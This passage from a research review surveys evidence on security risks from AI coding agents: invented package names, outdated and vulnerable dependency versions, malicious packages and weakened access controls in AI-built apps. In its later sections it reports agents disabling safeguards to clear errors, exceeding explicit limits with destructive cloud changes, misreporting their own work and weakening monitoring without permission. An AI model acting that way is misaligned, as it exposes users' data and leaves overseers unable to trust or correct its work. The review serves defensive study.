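Some remaining errors raise his count of invented packages, and others lower it. His table of import names covers only about 1,157 common cases, so a rarer mismatch still counts as an invented package. He also searched only for the basic "pip install" and "npm install" commands, so he missed names in requirements files and in the commands of other package managers.

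### How much the prompts matter

In Churilov's test, about 2% to 3% of package mentions were invented when the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and about 5% when they were tasks written by a model. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found a larger difference between two kinds of prompts when it tested six models while developing a detector. It used 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems built around widely used libraries, and 100 prompts that named niche or made-up libraries.

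In the first set, none of the 1,134 code samples contained invented packages, compared with 244 of 600 (41%) in the second. In the first set, 24 samples would have counted as errors if the researchers had not recognised "dateutil" and "cv2" as import names of real packages.

The zero result is encouraging for routine work with mainstream libraries, but the true rate could still be above zero. A rate of about 0.1% could easily produce no cases in a sample of this size, and all six models answered the same 189 tasks. The 41% figure reflects models following the prompt more than inventing libraries, because many of the prompts told the model to use a library that does not exist. A user who misremembers a name, or reads it in an earlier AI answer, could write such a prompt in good faith.

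The rate in Churilov's study, 2% to 3% of generations, lies between these extremes. Nobody knows how closely any of the three sets of prompts resembles what developers ask, so the rate in ordinary use could be several times lower. It could also be higher for people who work with unusual libraries.

### How many invented names does anyone register?

An invented name is a security problem only if somebody registers it. In April 2026, Churilov sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages. The next day he accidentally published the list in his own code repository, where it stayed until November. He then compared registrations of the exposed names with registrations of similar names that had never been public.

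People registered packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. The rate was the same for published and unpublished names. In the main comparison, people had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%, so it is weak evidence that publishing a list is harmless.

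A registration may not be an attack, since researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files of the other 22, so more of them may have carried malware. He also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the models ran, but these belong under unsafe real packages.

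These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an answer names a package that someone later registers. The average share of generations with an invented package across the five models is 2.7%, so

2.7% of generations × 1.1% of names ≈ 0.03%,

or about 3 in 10,000 generations. On the same basis, about 1 generation in 85,000 would name the one package known to have carried malware.

The calculation assumes that models produce all the invented names equally often, which they do not. Treating the shared names separately makes little difference. One registered name with 26 mentions and 24 others with 1.7 each would give about 67 mentions in 199,840 answers, again about 3 in 10,000. But Churilov does not report how often the models produced each of the 25 registered names, and one very common name could appear more often than the other 24 combined.

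The estimate also depends on what attackers have done so far. The 104 shared names accounted for 2,699 mentions, or about one for every 74 answers. If someone could register all 104 names, the exposure on these prompts would be up to 45 times the estimate, even with no change in the models.

### Agents that search and install

All of these rates come from single answers by models without tools. A coding agent may search the web for a package before naming it, or run the installer and read the error if the name is wrong. Both should leave fewer invented names in the finished code. But when the agent runs the installer itself, there is no pause in which a person might notice a strange name. If an attacker has registered that name, the installer gives no error, and the malware runs during installation, before the code is finished.

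*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the only available rates at which agents actually ran installations of invented packages. The study tested whether innocent-looking instructions could make agents invent more packages. In the control condition, where agents had an ordinary set of instructions downloaded from a public marketplace, Claude Code ran an installation of an invented package in 3.3% of cases, and OpenHands and OpenCode each did so in 1.1%.

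These percentages would correspond to one to three events in about 90 tasks, so the difference between the agents means little. The agents apparently ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024 much weaker than the ones people usually run in Claude Code. The tasks came from the same model-written prompts that produced Churilov's higher rates. The study shows that agents run such commands without an attacker's encouragement, but it is weak evidence of how often current agents do so.

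Park directly compared agents with models. He gave eleven models 100 web-development tasks that each combined at least four specialised areas and asked for the latest libraries. Most answers contained no invented package, but some contained two to four. He then ran the ten worst tasks by hand in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, which he had connected to live documentation and web search, did better than both but occasionally invented a name.

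Part of that improvement may be due to chance. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, and some of those bad results were probably bad luck, so a second attempt would have looked better even without an agent. Trend Micro also sells security products, so it may have a commercial interest in the result. Still, the finding that live checks help is plausible and fits the evidence from a related mistake.

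When a user asks an agent to download a GitHub repository and gives only the project's name, the agent has to supply the owner's name to complete the address. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models. Without tools, the models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten popular repositories created in 2025, but 0.9% of the time for five famous ones created before 2019. Cursor's command-line agent got 6.6% of addresses wrong when it searched the web first and 99.1% wrong when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address.

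These rates can't be read as package rates, because an owner's name is much harder to guess than the name of a popular package, and the researchers picked recent projects that the models were unlikely to know. The agent also decided when to search, so the runs with and without a search differed in other ways, including which model was in use. Still, the gap is so wide that whether an agent looks a name up probably matters more than small differences between models. Churilov's rates can't be used to predict how often agents look names up.

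### What is known from real use

No published study reports how often agents in real use try to install packages that do not exist. A failed installation usually leaves no trace in the code that a developer commits, so most field studies, which rely on public repositories, can't measure this rate. Researchers could measure it from complete session logs or from registries' records of requests for missing names. People also mistype package names, which is why typosquatting works, but none of the studies above measured how often they request packages that don't exist, so there is no human baseline.

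Field data give some idea of how often agents have the opportunity to add a package that does not exist. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from five coding agents in repositories with more than 100 stars. Only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new package to the project's list of dependencies. The share was 2.8% for Python and 0.1% for TypeScript and JavaScript combined. Most agent work in established projects evidently relies on packages already in use, whereas half of Churilov's prompts came from descriptions of packages and so encourage the model to name one.

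That makes the controlled rates a poor guide to the average pull request. But the risk could be higher than 1.3%. Twist and Zhang did not check whether the added packages existed, and their method could not detect packages that an agent installed during a session but left out of the project's list. Their figure for TypeScript and JavaScript is 9 pull requests out of 7,480, which is surprisingly few for languages whose projects depend on so many small packages. The parser worked from partial changes to files and may have missed some additions. The sample also contains few new projects, which need far more packages than established ones.

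In the documented incidents, researchers registered an invented name to see what would happen. DZone, a site for software developers, describes an early case in which the researcher Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under a name that models had invented. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The Chinese company Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories, so some of the downloads may have come from people following that human-maintained page. Download counts also include automated copying and security scans.

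A case from January 2026 involved "react-codeshift", a package name that a model apparently made by blending the names of two real JavaScript tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the name to a single commit from October 2025, which added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository. At least two of them contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift through npx, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. Other users copied the repository, and by the time Eriksen registered the name, it appeared in 237 repositories. None of these was a major project, about 100 were direct copies, and one user accounted for more than 30.

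Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because mirrors and scanners fetch every new package. Downloads usually stop after that, but this package kept getting one to four a day for the five days he reports. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, infers that these came from agents following the skill's instructions. The counts do not show who or what made the requests, and they could equally have come from a person who copied the command. Twist and Zhang's method would have missed these downloads in either case, because npx can run a package without adding it to a project's dependencies.

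## Real packages that are outdated, vulnerable or malicious

A package can exist under exactly the name a model gives and still be a bad choice, for one of four reasons.

- A stale version is older than the package's newest release. It may be perfectly safe, but it lacks any fixes made since.
- A version with a published vulnerability has a flaw listed in a public database such as the CVE list. A later release usually fixes it.
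- A typosquat has a name that nearly matches a popular package's.
- Malware is a package that contains hostile code. Attackers write some malicious packages from scratch and hijack others. In 2026, malicious releases of LiteLLM, a real library for calling AI models, reached more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours, according to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026).

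The remedies for outdated and malicious packages can conflict. An agent that always installs the newest release avoids old flaws, but it will also be among the first to install a hijacked release.

### Why models choose old versions

A project lists its packages in a manifest, such as requirements.txt for Python. A line in that file can pin an exact version ("requests==2.31.0"), set a minimum ("requests>=2.31.0") or give only the name, which normally fetches the newest release. Pinning keeps the program's behaviour predictable, but the project doesn't get later security fixes until someone edits the line.

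A model that pins a version from memory tends to produce the one that appeared most often in its training data. Older releases appear in far more tutorials and manifests than recent ones, so the pinned version tends to be old even relative to the end of that data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and instructed them to write a version number beside each import. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the end of the model's training data. For Qwen3.5, whose data ran to January 2026, it dated from June 2023. The models also often produced the same version numbers, and 2.31.0 made up 75% of those they gave for the `requests` library.

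The models named a library version with a known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model. Those rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because the tasks cover only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and the prompt made the models name a version. When asked for a requirements file instead, the three commercial models named versions for only 6% to 15% of libraries.

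A counting rule also inflates the results. If a model named no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026 and counted any known flaws in it. In the requirements-file test, GPT-5.4 named a version about 176 times, yet 281 of its tasks count as vulnerable, so at least 105 of those were counted because of a version the researchers assumed. The rule also affects the main test, where the most common vulnerable version, Django 6.0.1, came out after the training data of nine of the ten models ended. The rule has less effect on the four models that named versions for over 90% of libraries, which had a vulnerable version in 46% to 52% of tasks.

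Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the instruction. Giving them a list of safer versions cut the share of affected tasks to between 11% and 28%. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training data ended, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot connect a version number to the warnings about it.

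### How often agents declare stale versions

An agent can look up the newest release, which a model answering from memory cannot do. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) measured how often two agents still ended up with an outdated version. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems, based on the most downloaded packages. Each task asked for a feature, such as a script for heavy matrix computations, without naming a package. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers excluded runs that did not use the expected package.

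| Ecosystem | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 stale | 30 of 30 stale |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Most of the stale runs come from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, such as tests, when a repository changes. Developers build these jobs from ready-made steps with version tags. Both agents wrote old tags, such as version 4 of a step whose newest release was 7.0.1. A version 4 tag still picks up new releases within version 4, so it is less of a problem than a pin on one exact release. Without GitHub Actions, the stale rate falls to 10% for Claude Code and 22% for OpenCode.

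The other differences depend on whether the agent looked up the version. The agents used commands such as "npm install", which fetch the newest release by default. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents relied on memory. For Maven, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. The Python result is much better than in Wang and colleagues' test because the models in that test had no registry to consult.

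An outdated version is not necessarily a mistake. Both agents chose an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on an old version of Java. Sharma and colleagues did not check how many of the outdated versions had known vulnerabilities, or have people do the same tasks for comparison. They cite a study in which 81.5% of software systems kept outdated packages, but most of those packages became outdated after they were added, whereas an agent can add a version that is already outdated.

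The YUL tool checks each declared version against the registry and blocks stale ones. With it on, Opus moved to the newest release in 39 of 42 stale runs and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack because the version was newer than any in its training data. In one run it responded that version 7 did not exist.

### Vulnerable versions in real pull requests

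Only 1.3% of the agent pull requests that Twist and Zhang examined added packages, and many of those packages came from a handful of pull requests that set up whole new projects. Agents named a version for 75% of the packages they added. The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go but only 47% in C#. Twist and Zhang count naming a version as good practice. It makes a project easier to reproduce, but it helps security only if the version is safe.

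*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called DepDec-Bench and supports it with a preliminary field study of 117,062 package changes in 2,807 popular repositories across seven ecosystems. For every package that a pull request added or updated, the researchers checked the chosen version for vulnerabilities that were already public when someone opened the pull request.

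| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Package changes, including removals | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| With a vulnerability already public | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices with a patched version available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
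| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

The rate was 1.5 times as high for agents as for people. Agents introduced slightly more vulnerable packages than they fixed, while people fixed three times as many as they introduced. The agents' mistakes were also harder to repair, because they required a major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, almost three times as often as people's did. Major upgrades can break the code that uses the package. This pattern is consistent with agents picking old versions from memory, since maintainers often stop patching old major versions.

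Packages added or updated by agents had critical vulnerabilities at about the same rate as those added or updated by people, about 7.7 and 7.6 per 1,000 packages. Agents' packages had more than twice the rate of high-severity vulnerabilities (16.7 per 1,000 against 7.1) and moderate ones (33.7 against 14.7).

Singla and colleagues count only the warnings available at the time, which makes their comparison of agent and human pull requests fairer. Suppose a developer adds a package in January and researchers disclose a flaw in it in March. A check against today's database would count that as a bad choice, although the developer could not have known. Older pull requests would also look worse because researchers have had longer to find flaws in the packages, which would distort the comparison if the agent and human pull requests came from different periods.

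Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether agents and people were doing the same tasks. The totals suggest that they were not. Human pull requests averaged 9.6 package changes each, against 1.6 for agents, so the human sample probably includes many bulk upgrades and clean-ups. Removing a vulnerable package counts as a fix, and removals made up 37% of the human changes but 29.5% of the agents'. Someone who deleted an abandoned part of a project would be credited with fixing every vulnerable package listed there. The net effect may therefore reflect the jobs people took on more than their judgement.

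Counting per pull request instead of per package reverses the result. People made 10 vulnerable choices per 100 pull requests and agents made 2.8, because people changed many more packages in each one. The rate per package better measures how well someone chooses versions, but a few very large pull requests could sway it, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The per-package result is moderate evidence that agents choose vulnerable versions somewhat more often than people do.

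The 2.46% also can't be combined with Twist and Zhang's 1.3% to estimate how many pull requests add a vulnerable package. Both studies used the same public collection, but Singla and colleagues counted roughly 24,000 additions by agents and Twist and Zhang only 2,128. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages and ignored lock files, the long machine-written lists of everything a project installs, but neither paper explains a difference that large. Singla and colleagues counted 924 vulnerable choices, which can affect at most 2.8% of the agents' pull requests. Maintainers also reject many pull requests, and merged only 57% of those that added packages in Twist and Zhang's data.

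### Why vendors report much higher rates

*State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) reports that 49% of the package versions imported by coding agents had known vulnerabilities, about 20 times the rate Singla and colleagues found. Plate and Compagna work for Endor Labs, which sells tools that vet packages. The figure comes from large-scale tests of AI recommendations, not from code that people proposed for their own projects. The report also found that giving agents tools made their choices three times as safe, so tests without tools are a poor predictor of how safely agents with tools choose packages.

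Sonatype, which sells package-security data, asked GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for 36,870 packages used in company software. Its report, *From Guesswork to Grounded*, found that 28% of the recommended versions did not exist. The advice improved security overall but made 345 packages (about 0.9%) less secure. Upgrading every package to its newest release improved security more than twice as much, but Sonatype estimates that it would take far more work.

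Newer models invent fewer package versions. In Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, the best of them invented about 6% of the versions they named. But the newer models also advised keeping the current version for about a third of packages, up from 17% for earlier models, and in 5% to 7% of those cases the current version had a known vulnerability. Sonatype proposes its own live data as the remedy, but the tests support the broader point that models choose versions badly when they cannot look anything up.

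### Typosquats and names with a malware history

All five models in Churilov's study had 104 invented package names in common. Adding, deleting or changing one character would turn 54 of these into the name of a registered package, and those 54 accounted for 58% of the mentions of the shared names. None of them was a typosquat at the time, because nobody had registered them. An attacker who registered one could catch both people who mistype the real name and people who copy the invented one from a model.

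Closeness to a real name is weaker evidence than it sounds. The registries are so crowded that 81 of the 104 names are within two edits of some package, but that package may be obscure and unrelated to what the model meant. The figure also does not measure how often models pick existing typosquats. Bagmar and Saraf's attack tests suggest that agents are fairly good at avoiding them. Misspelled names fooled agents less than the other tricks did, apparently because models have memorised the names of popular packages.

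Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed the malicious code before the models ran. On npm, a harmless placeholder now occupies each of the 13 names, so installing one would do no damage. Churilov does not report how often the models suggested these names. Attackers and models sometimes arrive at the same names, possibly because both tend to produce names that sound plausible.

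### Malicious packages in real use

No published study appears to measure how often coding agents install malicious packages in ordinary work, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Sonatype found that GPT-5 had recommended hijacked versions of two JavaScript packages, color and color-string, that stole cryptocurrency. The packages were hijacked after the model's training data ended, so the data could not have included the hijacking. Sonatype does not say how many of GPT-5's recommendations were for malicious packages.

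*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a commit, co-signed by Claude Opus on February 28, 2026, that added the package @solana-launchpad/sdk to a real cryptocurrency trading program. That package contained no malicious code, but it automatically installed a second package that stole credentials. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, links the attack to a North Korean group and counts 60 packages in the campaign over seven months.

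Pezo argues that the attackers wrote their documentation to appeal to coding agents and says the packages fooled agents more successfully than people. The article names only two users, the trading program and a bot that had posted about using the package, and gives no figures for people. As with leaked secrets, the co-signature does not show who chose the package. ReversingLabs sells package scanning, including an add-on for Claude Code.

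Singla and colleagues' method would probably have missed this case, because it checks the packages listed in a project's manifest, and the one listed here was only the bait. Their date rule counts only warnings already public on the day. This is fair for ordinary vulnerabilities, but a malicious package does its damage before anyone reports it, so the rule would count a new one as safe.

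## Weakened access controls

Anyone can look up whether a package exists or has a known vulnerability. No public list records who should be able to read a clinic's appointments, so access that the owner did not mean to allow is harder to detect. Weakened access control takes four main forms:

- A missing check in application code. A page at /orders/1041 shows a customer's order, but the server never checks that the visitor placed it. Anyone who changes the number to 1042 sees someone else's order.
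- An open database rule. The database answers requests from people it should refuse, whatever the application's own pages allow.
- An over-broad cloud role. A program needs to read one storage folder, but its role lets it read, change and delete everything in the account.
- A safeguard that an agent disables to finish its task. Login keeps failing during a test, so the agent adds an address that skips the login.

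Auditors can find a missing access check in the finished program, but they need the commit history or a session log to show that an agent removed it.

### Why scanners miss an open database

Suppose someone asks Lovable, a platform that builds web apps from written descriptions, for a clinic booking app. The app keeps its data in Supabase, a hosted database service that gives every table its own web address. The app's pages run in the visitor's browser and fetch data directly from those addresses, using a key that Supabase intends to be public and that anyone can find in the page's code. Row-level security protects the data through database rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change.

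When a patient logs in, the page requests the appointments that carry that patient's ID. The screen shows the right bookings, and the app passes any test the owner is likely to try. But the patient's browser sends the request, so the patient can copy it, delete the filter and send it again. If the table has no row-level rules, the database returns everyone's appointments. Two lines of database code would prevent this:

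```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;
create policy "own rows" on appointments for select using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

The first line makes the database withhold every row unless a rule allows access. The second lets logged-in patients read the rows that carry their own ID.

The flaw in this app is two missing lines, so static analysis has no insecure line to match. The request is ordinary and the public key is legitimate. A safe app's repository might lack those two lines too, because owners can also set the access rules in Supabase's control panel.

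A specialised tool can list the tables that have no rules, but it can't determine what access the owner wants to allow. A rule that ends in "using (true)" lets everyone read every row, which is fine for the clinic's opening hours but would expose its appointments. According to Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, the security scan that Lovable added in April 2025 checked only whether a table had any rule. Palmer's technical overview, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes the wider problem as rules that don't match the app's business logic.

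### The 2025 Lovable exposures

Palmer worked in developer relations at Replit, a competitor of Lovable. In March 2025 he examined Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He retrieved the email addresses of about 500 users by editing one request.

Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to test 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. The script visited each homepage, recorded the page's requests for outside data and changed each request to ask for all the data. Palmer reports inadequate access rules in 170 projects (10.3%), at 303 addresses in all. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

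The true rate could be higher, because the script looked only at homepages and never logged in. It could also be lower, because Palmer doesn't explain how the script told private tables from those the owners meant to publish, such as an online shop's product list, which would also return every row. Replit competes with Lovable and stood to gain from the findings, though Palmer reported the problem to Lovable privately two months before he published them in full.

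Linkable also shows that an access rule can exist without protecting the data. When Palmer returned in May, the database appeared to restrict logged-in users, but he could bypass the restriction by removing the login credentials from his request. He could then read the data and add a record marked as paid without paying.

NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the vulnerability, classifies it as incorrect authorization and marks it as disputed. Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Who is responsible doesn't affect the number of exposed projects. But many customers use such a platform because they can't write access rules themselves, so they have difficulty noticing when one is missing.

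### Later scans of deployed apps

A much larger scan found a lower rate. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that researchers analysed 159,041 Lovable apps and found about 4,000 (2.5%) that leaked private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. Lovable may have improved since Palmer's test, but the rates also measure different things. Palmer's scan could count an app with an open but empty table as inadequately protected, even though the table has no private data to leak.

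The highest published rate comes from Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026). The company, which sells security tools, scanned apps that used Supabase and were built with Lovable, Replit and other AI builders, and found at least one flaw in 1,046 of them. The same number lacked a Permissions-Policy header, an optional setting that limits which browser features a page can use, so this minor omission could account for the entire 98%. The company also counted the public Supabase key as a high-severity flaw on 308 sites, although its article says the key is public by design.

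Symbiotic Security found a critical flaw in 16% of the apps, but this figure is doubtful too. It depends mostly on 172 sites where the company says anyone can delete records. The company also says it modified no data, so it presumably relied on the database's response to a test request. When row-level rules block a deletion, the database finds no rows to delete and can still report success. By contrast, a blocked attempt to add a row produces an error, and the scan found only 14 sites that let anyone add rows. The deletion count may therefore include many protected sites.

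Its most reliable figure is probably the 39 sites (3.6%) with tables that anyone could read, but the denominator is uncertain. The scanner needed a site's public key to test its tables, and it found keys on only 308 sites. If it could test only those, the rate was 12.7%, close to Palmer's.

Escape's *Methodology* describes a scan of 5,600 apps, about 4,000 of them from Lovable. Escape, which sells security scanners, reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and 175 instances of exposed personal data. It checked suspected access flaws by repeating requests without login credentials. We can't calculate the share of apps with a flaw from these counts, because one app can have many. Escape considers the counts a lower bound because it avoided intrusive tests and excluded sites that appeared to be about health or education.

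Other large counts can also mislead. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, reports more than 16,000 cases of AI-built apps with open databases, which does not by itself give a rate. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, of which about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) gives a different account of the same investigation, in which roughly 5,000 assets looked corporate and just over 2,000 of those, or about 0.5% of all the assets, held sensitive data.

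| Scan | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, Replit | 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | Inadequate database rules | 10.3% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built apps using Supabase | Tables readable without login | 3.6% |
| Researchers cited by Ganglani | 159,041 Lovable apps | Leaked private data | 2.5% |
| RedAccess, reported by The Hacker News | 380,000 public web assets | Sensitive corporate data | 0.5% |

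These samples include only apps made with AI builders. Without the same scan of human-built apps, nobody can tell how much of the exposure comes from the AI. Beginners who set up Supabase by hand could also forget to set its access rules. Some of RedAccess's cases may not involve faulty code, since an employee can publish an internal tool to the open web by choosing the wrong setting.

### An audit of 200 vibe-coded apps

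These scans test apps from the outside. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), the most thorough study of deployed AI-built apps, also examined the source code. In vibe coding, an agent writes nearly all the code.

They first searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, such as Claude's settings folder, and found 74,800 repositories. Removing tutorials, very small or large projects and those with little documentation left 38,078. They then classified an app as vibe-coded if its first commit carried an AI signature and AI-signed commits made up at least 90% of all commits and 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 apps, including 8,695 web apps. Of the web apps, 984 were live on the internet, and they audited a random 200 of those.

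The researchers audited each app four times, using two agents (Claude Code and GitHub Copilot) with two sets of security instructions. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates and keeping only flaws introduced by an AI-written commit, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless test on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Counting all 2,125 candidates would have made the total almost 80% higher.

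Two outside researchers checked 20 of the apps for flaws the audits had missed, without seeing the audit results, and found nothing new. With only 20 apps checked, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. The audit method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app.

Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). Broken access control was the most common kind, with 339 flaws (28.6% of the total) in 128 apps (64%). About 79% of these flaws were high or critical severity, compared with 66% of all flaws. Roughly three-quarters were in server code, where a missing check can expose other users' data. In Xint's controlled tests, reported by SecurityWeek, missing checks on individual records made up 28% of flaws in a large existing app but 11% in small new ones.

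The 64% figure is probably too low for weakened access controls as defined here, because Deng and colleagues count missing or ineffective login and session checks separately, as authentication failures. Those affected 51.5% of apps. Together the two categories account for 43% of all flaws, but Deng and colleagues do not report how many apps had a flaw in either category.

An audit rate of 64% is compatible with the 2.5% to 10% from most outside scans. Those scans looked for open tables or leaked data that a stranger could reach quickly. The audits also covered missing checks behind a login, administrative functions and other weaknesses that are easier to find with access to the code.

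The study has no human-built comparison group. It cites a 3.74% rate of broken access control from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of web security risks, but warns against comparing that figure directly with its own 64%. The OWASP data cover different applications and come from different methods. The study's four AI audits and live test would probably also find more flaws in human-built apps than OWASP's methods did.

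The sample includes only apps with public source code, and half of the 9,041 vibe-coded projects went from first to last commit in about eight days or less. Company software that goes through review might do much better. The main findings were similar for the Claude Code and Lovable groups, so they do not depend on one tool. The reviewers had to infer the owners' intentions from the code and the live site, so they may have misjudged some of them.

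### Forgotten checks and disabled safeguards

Deng and colleagues also traced each of the 1,186 flaws to a cause. More than half (55.5%) came from security rules that the user had not mentioned and the agent had not applied, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 9.3% came from changes the agent made in only part of the program. In one app, the agent added a key check to new addresses but left 11 old ones unprotected. Unfinished work caused 4.2%, including a login page that accepted any password because the agent had left only a note to add the check later.

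In 100 cases (8.4%), the agent weakened or bypassed a safeguard to fix a visible error. One agent responded to a Supabase login failure by adding a second login route with a hardcoded username and password. These 100 cases mainly involved access control, and 77% were high or critical severity. Agents in this sample therefore left out protection far more often than they removed it. But these percentages cover all types of vulnerability, and the paper doesn't break them down for access control alone.

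The researchers then tested whether a newer model would repeat the mistakes. They restored 70 projects to the point before a flaw appeared, asked the model for the same feature and ran each task three times. With a short, non-expert request, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). The rate was 48% on tasks where the original agent had weakened a safeguard to fix an error, though there were only nine of these.

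Adding to the prompt that the code should be "ready for production" cut the overall rate to 11.0%, and security instructions for the agent cut it to 11.9%. A detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally. The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than Terra, at 26.2%. These rates come from tasks on which an agent had already failed, so they would be too high for ordinary work, and the comparison between prompts is more useful.

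Across all the settings, the flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of them, the agent acknowledged the risk but left the flaw in place, often adding a warning or comment instead of fixing the code.

### Agents that exceed their bounds

It is rarely clear from finished code what the user had told the agent not to do, so *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examines 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 repositories, including 5,785 sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected the agent's work. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 genuine.

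An episode can fall into more than one category, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. "Editor" means agents built into a code editor, and "terminal" means agents that people run from a command line.

| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
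| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

These percentages, including the 38% for broken constraints, are shares of the episodes, not of sessions. Many of the broken constraints, such as a request to reuse an existing to-do list, had nothing to do with security. Other violations were more serious, including unauthorised changes to cloud systems that put user data at risk.

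In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent exceeded an explicit limit on its authority. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent repeatedly changed the settings for the app's user accounts in Terraform, a tool that creates and replaces cloud resources. According to the developer, one change destroyed existing user data, and a later one would have deleted the accounts again.

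The exact percentages for damage are uncertain because the model that rated severity agreed with the human experts on only 64% of a test sample. When the researchers used another model to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, the share of hard-to-reverse episodes stayed below 2%, so the finding that visible, lasting damage was rare is sound.

This is weak evidence of how often agents weaken access controls, because the study can detect only mistakes that a user noticed and objected to. In the clinic example, the owner would see a working booking page and have no reason to complain, so the session would count as free of problems even though the database was open to strangers. The study also misses cases in which a developer undid the agent's work without objecting.

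The low rate of lasting damage also depended on people watching the agent. Among problems with a fix recorded in the log, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%. A separate analysis of thousands of recorded sessions found serious cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in about 2% of sessions.

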